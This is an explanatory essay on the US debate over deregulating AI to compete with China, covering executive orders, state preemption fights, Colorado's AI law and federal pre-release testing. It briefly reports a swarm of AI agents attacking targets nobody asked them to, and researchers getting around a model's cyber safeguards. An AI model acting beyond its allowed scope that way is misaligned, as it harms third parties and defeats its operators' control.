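# Foreign Competition in AI and the Case For and Against Domestic Deregulation

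## The dispute and its terms

Governments that see artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power often argue that regulating their own developers helps a foreign rival. In the United States the rival is China, and the argument supports deregulation, which means repealing, blocking, weakening or declining to pass binding rules on those who build or use AI. Critics answer that weak rules create other dangers, some of which would also help China.

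The dispute had mostly concerned particular bills and orders until September 2026, when it widened to the pace of AI development itself. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking his industry to slow down for two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to do so much of the work of building their successors that progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control it. Second, in the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more skilled swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He wanted enough delay for safety work and outside checks to keep up, but not a halt. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, lists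 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among Amodei's supporters, and adds that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement.

President Donald Trump responded the next day from his golf resort in Ireland, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". According to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, he conceded that some regulation was needed but named no rule, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces". On Monday he described calls for federal action as part of a conspiracy that could let China overtake the United States. The Chinese government also disliked the essay, because it asked the US government to keep advanced chips from China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)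 reports that a foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei and Trump agree that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. What they disagree about is the price of caution.

### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The lead is how many months or years one country or developer is ahead of a rival. If the lead is six months, the rival's best model today is as capable as the leader's best model was six months ago. Compute is the processing power that advanced chips supply for training and running these models.

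AI developers can gain capabilities from each other's models in several ways. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which reproduces part of the stronger model's ability at low cost.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers intend. Loss of control, the failure that worries people most, occurs when a system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop. In a race to the bottom, competitors cut safety one after another because each fears losing to those who cut first. In an open letter that thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies described the pressure behind such a race and wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

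Preemption is federal law displacing state law, and "floor preemption" displaces only state rules weaker than the federal one. Export controls require a government licence to sell or give access to goods abroad, and in this dispute they mainly concern advanced AI chips. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. The Trump administration now prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so VOA writes "SI" in its news reports. Elsewhere the term means AI far beyond human ability, and Amodei's supporters and critics usually use it that way.

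### Four foreign risks

American officials who cite China in this debate may have any of four dangers in mind, and the remedies differ.

One is dominance, in which a rival gains so large an advantage that it can dictate terms, militarily or economically. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that if China pulled away on AI, nothing else would matter, and he indicated that the American defence budget would be no protection (Bloomberg, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). Amodei's essay endorses Bessent's view and gives AI-driven drones as an example of how China could dominate democracies if it led in AI.

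Hostile use doesn't require a lead, because a government or criminal group with a model good enough to break into a power grid can do so even if better models exist elsewhere. David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs a White House advisory council, regards this as the real problem. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*, he predicts that Chinese and other models will have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, likewise wrote that foreign AI tools now threaten his country's critical infrastructure. A longer lead helps against hostile use mainly by giving defenders more time to repair their systems.

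Another danger is theft or diversion, in which a rival obtains American models, methods or chips without developing them. On the day Bessent spoke, the FBI and two other US agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American frontier models since at least late 2024. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, was a common practice. Faster American development does little to reduce this danger, because rivals can copy the improved models too.

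The last danger is an accident abroad that spreads. Software that escapes its operators' control in one country can reach machines in another. Amodei expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and a developer hurrying to catch up has reason to take more of them. An American lead does not prevent a Chinese accident, and racing for that lead could provoke one, so the argument for deregulation applies most directly to dominance.

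### Rules at home and rules that face outward

Some rules bind domestic developers, such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to follow safety protocols and report catastrophic risks. Other rules limit what foreigners can buy, use or copy, such as the chip export controls of October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy as combining offence and defence, with Washington promoting its own companies while slowing China's.

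People who favour one kind of rule often oppose the other. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip designer Nvidia, dismisses AI risks as overblown and objects to chip restrictions, which he says have not slowed China. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) contrasts him with Amodei, who wants safety rules at home and strict controls abroad. Both men have money at stake, because China was one of Nvidia's largest markets and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The Trump administration prefers few binding rules at home and restricts chip exports, though it licenses some, including Nvidia's H200 processors.

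The two kinds overlap. In June 2026 the administration blocked two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it relied on export-control law because the United States has no AI-specific safety statute. A rule requiring American companies to guard their models against spies would also belong to both kinds.

### The argument for speed

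The case against domestic rules runs through five premises:

1. A rival's lead in AI would do grave harm.
2. The present American lead is small enough to lose.
3. Domestic rules cost a meaningful amount of time.
4. The lost time is worse than the harm the rules would prevent.
5. The rivals cannot slow down together.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who accepts that a Chinese lead would be a disaster can still support regulation, for instance because the rules would delay AI development by only a few weeks.

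Bessent and Amodei both assert that a rival's lead would do grave harm. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that nobody has said what the lead would be in. One country might have the best model on mathematics tests while the other has more AI in its factories and vehicles, and drones need minerals, engineers and supply chains regardless of test results. In his view, the lead that matters is a specific, lasting gap in capability that the other side cannot counter. He also thinks a very large American lead could be dangerous, because Beijing might act before the lead became permanent. His demand for precision is fair, though it leaves open whether such a gap could appear. No past case shows how an AI advantage of several months affects the balance of power, so the evidence has to come from earlier technological races, formal models and simulation exercises.

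The two sides largely agree on the size of the American lead. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," Sacks said in June, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, adding that every month counts. The following month he pointed to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had taken first place on a ranking of coding ability, as a further warning, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). People who want a slowdown use nearly the same figure. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months and attributes its small size partly to American help. Tests of models and counts of chips can establish how far apart the two countries are, but they are much less useful for predicting how quickly the gap would close.

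How much regulation burdens AI companies depends on the rule. Reporting accidents, for example, takes less time than obtaining a licence. Sacks opposes an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Trump objected to regulation more broadly in his December 2025 order, writing that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026).

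A delay at home may also shorten the lead by less than the length of the delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, because they learn from American outputs, proven methods and cheap second-hand training data. Suppose this is worth six months of progress to them. If American companies then hold back each new model for six months of tests, Chinese companies wait six months longer for new material to learn from, and the gap may barely move. By this estimate, China would trail by 13 to 14 months if it could not follow so closely. But the calculation rests on scarce evidence about distillation, and it supports delaying releases rather than a true slowdown. ChinaTalk itself reckons that limits on compute or on automated research would use up a chunk of the lead. Economic studies of regulation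 are also relevant to the cost of rules, mostly by analogy with older industries.

The two sides disagree about whether the time lost to regulation would be worse than the harm it prevented, and neither disaster has happened. Trump believes that AI will do more good than bad "by a lot" and that critics describe things that will never occur. ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes a more careful argument from Sacks at length. He says that companies already face lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already avoid unpredictable models, so a worried developer can slow down without permission. If he is right, new rules would add delay and little safety. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but that no company will take that time while its competitors press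 on. Records of incidents at American developers can test part of this disagreement by showing what liability and the market failed to prevent.

The claim that a joint slowdown is impossible matters because neither rival would lose ground if both slowed equally. Sacks considers China "very unlikely" to join an agreement. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* goes further and argues that satellites cannot observe AI development, so a pact would slow only the country that kept its word. Amodei concedes much of this. Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate* reports his view that rivalry with China is the hardest dilemma for any speed limit and that a verification system could take years to build. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI's dangers, told American television that he hopes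 Chinese developers who study the same problems will also decide to go slowly, in which case mutual slowing "should be easy". Otherwise, he warned, the two countries risk running the same dangerous race. The diplomatic record is the relevant evidence, but it can show only what the two governments have signed and kept, not what they could agree to after a serious scare.

### The counterargument

Opponents of deregulation can accept that the United States is in a contest with China and still argue against weak rules. They say weak rules make accidents, theft and public backlash more likely, and any of these could cause the United States to lose its lead.

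An accident could cause the halt that deregulation was meant to avoid. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, imagines an AI failure that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million. He expects Trump to negotiate directly with Xi Jinping afterwards, without the technology to verify that China had stopped. A rival could also steal a model that took a year to build. The developer would then keep little advantage from that year's work, so a security requirement that delays it by a month may be worthwhile.

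The administration is already worried about a backlash. Trump warned in August that public opposition to data centres risked giving China the upper hand. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, argues in reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ* that letting the industry run unchecked has hurt both the country and the industry. This seems to be the weakest part of the reply, at least for data centres, because the complaints AP describes concern farmland, water and electricity bills, which a safety test for frontier models would not address. Sacks blames the alarm on companies that frighten the public about their own products and on politicians in an election season.

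Opponents of deregulation also have to show that specific rules would have prevented known failures, because a badly designed rule can delay work for months without preventing any. Case reports of accidents, theft and chip smuggling are the way to test whether a rule would have worked, and surveys can show what the public objects to.

### Positions between the two

Trump, Sacks and Huang are closest to the full argument for speed, though Huang would sell China more chips than the others have allowed. House Speaker Mike Johnson wants "some guardrails" as long as the country keeps its edge. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a January 2025 opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, urged the incoming administration to combine energetic development with strong export controls, a combination that people with quite different views on domestic rules can support.

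Others want a single national policy. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* accepts that AI needs regulation but argues that fifty state frameworks would damage competitiveness, since states would either gut their rules to attract investment or use them to extract favours. Amodei (2026) also wants a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and limits on the speed of development, but rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. The two proposals differ over the role of the states. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as intending his list as a minimum and opposing broad preemption of state laws.

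Some Democrats in Congress go much further than he does. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants an urgent pause in advanced development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Other critics reject the premise of a race. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and set off the arms race both feared.

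Amodei had answered that charge in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. He said that if the two countries were neck and neck, nothing would hold either of them back, so a secure American lead makes caution possible. But he also wants Beijing's help, which complicates his position. In KPBS's report, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing's side while Washington restricts China's access to compute.

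## Deregulation and preemption in the name of competition

The argument for speed has guided federal policy since January 2025. The Trump administration began with the AI rules it had inherited from Joe Biden, which were few and easy to remove. It then turned to the AI laws that states had started passing, which have been much harder to displace. A president can revoke a predecessor's order alone, but only Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court can displace a state law, and Congress has declined to do so more than once.

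### Removing the federal rules

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Biden's order, from October 2023, had required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training runs and the results of their safety tests. According to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a reprint of part of the federal code, the revocation came in Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's measures. People often credit the revocation to Order 14179 instead, which Trump signed three days later.

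Trump's Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and described some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. Most of the order's legal effects fell on the government itself, and it placed no new duties on private developers. Officials had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how federal agencies buy and use AI, and Trump's advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

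Vice President JD Vance made the argument abroad on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He told the governments there that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He also warned them against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes. Much of his complaint concerned European rules for American companies, so in his version of the argument the foreign threat came partly from allies. The speech changed no law, though the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's joint declaration.

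### The moratorium and the Action Plan

In May 2025 House Republicans added to their budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. The provision's text included no rationale, but its supporters cited competition. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, had chaired a hearing that month titled "Winning the AI Race". The Senate version would have required states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted certain federal broadband funds.

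The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strike the provision, Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* (2026) reports. Since the ban never became law, the states kept all their powers. The privacy group EPIC counts 40 state attorneys general and hundreds of legislators, from both parties, among the ban's opponents in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The margin probably overstates the opposition in the Senate, because Cruz himself voted to strike the ban after a last-minute compromise with one of its Republican critics collapsed.

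Three weeks later the White House published the action plan that Order 14179 had called for, under the title *Winning the Race*. Its introduction claims that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan recommended that agencies steer AI-related funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. These recommendations bound nobody outside the executive branch. They did not all call for less government, since the plan also recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Trump was blunter when he announced the plan. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* quotes him asking for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states".

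In November, Trump again pressed Congress to act. He wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily, in a post quoted by WLF (2026), a legal foundation sympathetic to business. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper for the liberal Center for American Progress, reports that House Republican leaders were then considering attaching the measure to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts at least two failed attempts to pass a moratorium before Trump acted on his own.

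### How Order 14365 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. He wrote that Americans "are in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that excessive state regulation stood in the way of winning. He objected that state laws create 50 different regimes, which are especially hard on start-ups, that some force developers to build ideological bias into models, and that some reach beyond the state's borders. Only the first objection obviously relates to the speed of AI development.

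An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump told his officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful on some other ground.
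- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state laws. It had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that compel companies to disclose information in ways that might violate the Constitution.
- The Commerce Department also had to make states with such laws ineligible for part of the money in the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment programme, which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks.
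- Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep its grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while the money lasted.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when its own statute already preempts them.

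In the last part of the order, Trump told two advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would preempt state laws, but not those on child safety, data centres and other computing infrastructure, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions limit only what the advisers could propose to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. Excélsior's description of the order as exempting child-protection rules is therefore too broad.

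Some of these measures are legally doubtful. The argument from interstate commerce became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court has also held that conditions on federal grants must be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and Congress wrote nothing about AI laws into the broadband programme. The order seems written to meet this objection, because it requires the Commerce Department to explain how fragmented AI rules would undermine broadband projects. Even if the legal basis is weak, the threat can still work, because a state that depends on federal grants may not want to risk losing them by challenging the condition.

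### The March 2026 framework

The advisers' draft became the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes it as nonbinding recommendations to Congress, so it created no legal duties for states or companies.

The paper proposed that Congress preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" or conflict with the national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and the protection of children, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development because, the paper argued, it is an "inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications".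 They also could not penalise developers for other people's illegal use of their models.

This argument differs from the one about lost time because it would apply even to a state law that put no burden on developers. It objects to California making national security policy. The objection is serious, and the federal government has primary responsibility for foreign affairs. But it supports strict federal rules as much as weak ones, because if AI development matters so much to national security, the federal government presumably ought to oversee it.

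The framework offers little on that subject. It recommends that Congress rely on existing regulators and industry standards rather than create a new federal body to make AI rules. National security agencies would get enough technical expertise to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, in consultation with developers, but developers would have no duty to test their models or report accidents. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls the four-page document "thin on details". A June 2026 order on frontier models later addressed some of what the framework had left out.

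### Colorado and the Federal Trade Commission

The Attorney General set up the task force by memorandum on 9 January 2026. Its first visible action, according to LexBlog, was against Colorado, whose AI law Trump had singled out in the order. The law, SB 24-205, would have required developers and users of AI to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as the department's first intervention in a case about state AI regulation.

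In the Justice Department's press release (2026), Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate made the argument from foreign competition, saying that "America's success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers to innovation" and that laws like Colorado's threatened national and economic security. A court cannot strike down a state law because of competition with China, and the department's legal claim was instead that Colorado had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It alleged that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences between races or sexes but exempted some discrimination that aimed to increase diversity.

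A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement of the Colorado AI Act on 27 April, and a replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect, as McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) recounts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law sets transparency and documentation duties and gives consumers certain rights when an automated tool "materially" influences an important decision about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. EPIC thinks the replacement may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

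The administration can reasonably count this as a success, though it is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once, in 2025, and Governor Jared Polis had supported the ten-year moratorium, which would have suspended it. The legislators might well have narrowed the law without the lawsuit. The law is also an odd test of the argument about China, because it dealt with how banks, colleges and employers choose among applicants, which has little to do with how soon a company can train its next frontier model.

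The FTC missed its 11 March deadline and published a proposed statement in July. The FTC argues that a developer deceives users who expect a straight answer by altering a model's truthful output to serve a state's goal. Federal law forbids businesses to deceive consumers, so on this view the developer cannot obey a state law requiring such changes without breaking federal law. The FTC (2026) called such a law "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal rules, and used Colorado's original act as its example. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that Colorado had replaced that act two months before the FTC published the statement.

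EFF (2026), a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the commission has no authority to preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that the First Amendment bars a federal agency from deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough. The objection about authority looks strong, because an agency uses a policy statement to explain how it reads its own statute, and a court is free to read the statute differently. The preemption theory also covers only state laws that change a model's output to users, so it would not reach a law that requires a developer to report accidents.

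### The states that legislated anyway

The state laws most relevant to competition with China regulate frontier developers, and the administration's campaign did not prevent them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, three months after the moratorium failed. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish information about each new model at release, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

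New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, little more than a week after Order 14365. The act has similar requirements for safety plans, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315.

Neither the California law nor the New York one makes a developer wait for a government permit before releasing a model, so they are poor examples of rules that could directly cause the United States to lose its lead. A developer might still delay a release to finish the paperwork. It might also become more cautious, as the legislators wanted, because it has to publish its plans and can be penalized for ignoring them.

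### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

When leading developers asked for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump used the same argument against them. AP reports that in Ireland on 13 September he also said that winning would help deal with the risks. The next day he wrote in a post, quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), that the only control or guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

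Trump's more substantial claim was that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". If so, new AI laws might add little. Trump did not list the powers, but he could have pointed to the export-control law that his administration had used against Anthropic in June. But nobody knows in advance when the government will use such powers, and a developer planning a release may find that uncertainty worse than a published rule.

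House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He preferred that technology companies take the lead in making AI safer. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted Congress to slow the pace of development, but AP notes that neither man proposed concrete steps.

Trump repeated his position on 19 November to leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. He called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News organisations disagree about what he said next. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quote him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust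 regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the phrase as "any form of robust regulation". Opposing "globalist" regulation would mean refusing international bodies and treaties, whereas opposing "robust" regulation would rule out strong domestic laws too. The difference matters less than it seems because, by every account, he added that he also opposed anything that would control or stifle the technology. Days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened the rules on Chinese companies' access to American chips in other countries.

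### One standard or fifty

The industry's case against a patchwork of state laws is stronger than the administration's choice of Colorado as an example suggests. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. If one large state requires a particular safeguard, the developer will probably build it for all its customers, including people who have no vote in that state. If two states have incompatible requirements, the developer may have to make different versions or stay out of one market. Small companies can't hire lawyers to handle all this the way big ones can. The White House fact sheet accompanying Order 14365, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls the result "inconsistent and costly".

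Companies linked deregulation to competition with China before the White House did. In March 2025, responding to the administration's request for comments on its upcoming action plan, OpenAI proposed relief from state rules and warned that the American lead was narrowing. But the industry was not unanimous. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Amodei argued publicly against the moratorium, though he shared most of the administration's worries about China.

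The complaint about a patchwork of state laws seems weak at present when applied to frontier AI laws. Hochul had the RAISE Act amended to follow California's law closely, and both apply their main duties only to very large developers, so the start-ups that Trump's order mentions are mostly exempt. The complaint has more force against the many state laws on hiring tools, chatbots and other everyday products, where small companies are common and the rules differ more, but these laws have the least bearing on frontier AI.

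Defenders of the states reply that states acted because Congress had not. AP observes that even narrow attempts at federal rules have failed over the years. Preempting state laws would therefore remove existing rules in exchange for a national standard that may never be adopted, or may contain very little. States can also try different approaches and correct them, as Colorado did with its law, and a mistake in one state's law does less damage than a mistake in a federal statute.

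Both sides could in principle accept a federal law with real requirements, but they would still have to choose between uniformity and state independence. Floor preemption, which allows stricter state laws, would leave much of the patchwork in place. Full preemption would remove the patchwork, but states could no longer respond if the federal rules proved too weak. WLF, which favors one national law, concedes that preemption needs bipartisan compromise "even with all three branches of the federal government involved". In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat released the latest attempt at such a compromise, a draft bill called the Great American AI Act.

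The official documents are good evidence of the reasons the administration gave for its policies, but weak evidence that those reasons are true. The two main orders and the March framework do not name China, and they do not estimate how many months a state law delays a developer or how many months of its lead the country can safely lose. The documents also don't establish that competition was the main motive. In Colorado, the government's lawyers and its press office gave different reasons for opposing the same law.

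## Federal testing and access control since spring 2026

In spring 2026, after more than a year of removing AI rules, the Trump administration began to supervise the release of the most capable models. National security was again the reason, but officials now worried less about Chinese dominance than about hostile use of AI, including American models.

### Mythos and Order 14409

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company said the model had found serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and it gave access only to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. The news changed the mind of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that she cited Mythos's cyber capabilities as her reason for backing a federal AI bill that would displace some state laws.

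The White House drafted an order on testing frontier AI models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing that day, citing competition with China. According to thezvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Trump feared the order would be too burdensome, and for several days observers believed that David Sacks and Elon Musk had persuaded him to drop it. He signed it on 2 June after one change.

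Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting American leadership to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then gives officials 60 days to set up a testing system for frontier models, which works as follows:

1. Government experts run classified tests of a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
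2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, and the order does not limit how long the partners can have exclusive access. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was likely to escape its operators' control but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

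Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. It creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) promises stronger cybersecurity and continued American leadership.

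A month of testing probably shortens the American lead by less than a month, for the reason ChinaTalk gives about delayed releases. But the developer loses a month of sales and of learning from its customers.

Trump's officials could also point out that participation is voluntary. The order says nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this limit applies only to that section, and the order's final provisions preserve all the powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

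### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied by suspending both models for everyone that evening, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

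The bureau acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other models could do the same tasks and that defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate before turning to export controls. The government never disclosed a specific threat, so outsiders can't judge whether it overreacted. If Anthropic was right about the other models, suspending Fable 5 did little to stop attackers.

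In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms for ending the suspension. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. The two sides negotiated these terms privately. The Atlantic Council considers export controls the wrong tool because they normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, whereas this order denied an entire service to a class of people.

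The suspension may also have hurt American competitiveness. A foreign business that lost access to its AI model overnight has some reason to prefer a Chinese open-weight model, because American officials cannot switch it off.

### Why commentators call it licensing

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unavailable to the public. A month later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that nobody outside it knew which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a participating developer could still share models with other governments.

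The White House denies that it approves releases. This is legally correct, because a developer may release a model without asking. The case for calling this licensing depends on what happens in practice. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a process with no published criteria or deadlines, in which the government applies pressure and companies probably calculate that resisting would hurt them more than complying. During the eight weeks in which officials were writing the framework, the government shut off Fable 5 and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a restricted group of users for two weeks. The criteria for choosing the organisations with access were also secret, and officials who influence that choice can hold back a release without refusing it.

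The pressure on AI developers can fairly be described as "licensing", but the present arrangement gives them none of the protections of an ordinary licensing process. A company applying for an ordinary licence can read the conditions, expect a decision and usually appeal against it.

### Secrecy and favouritism

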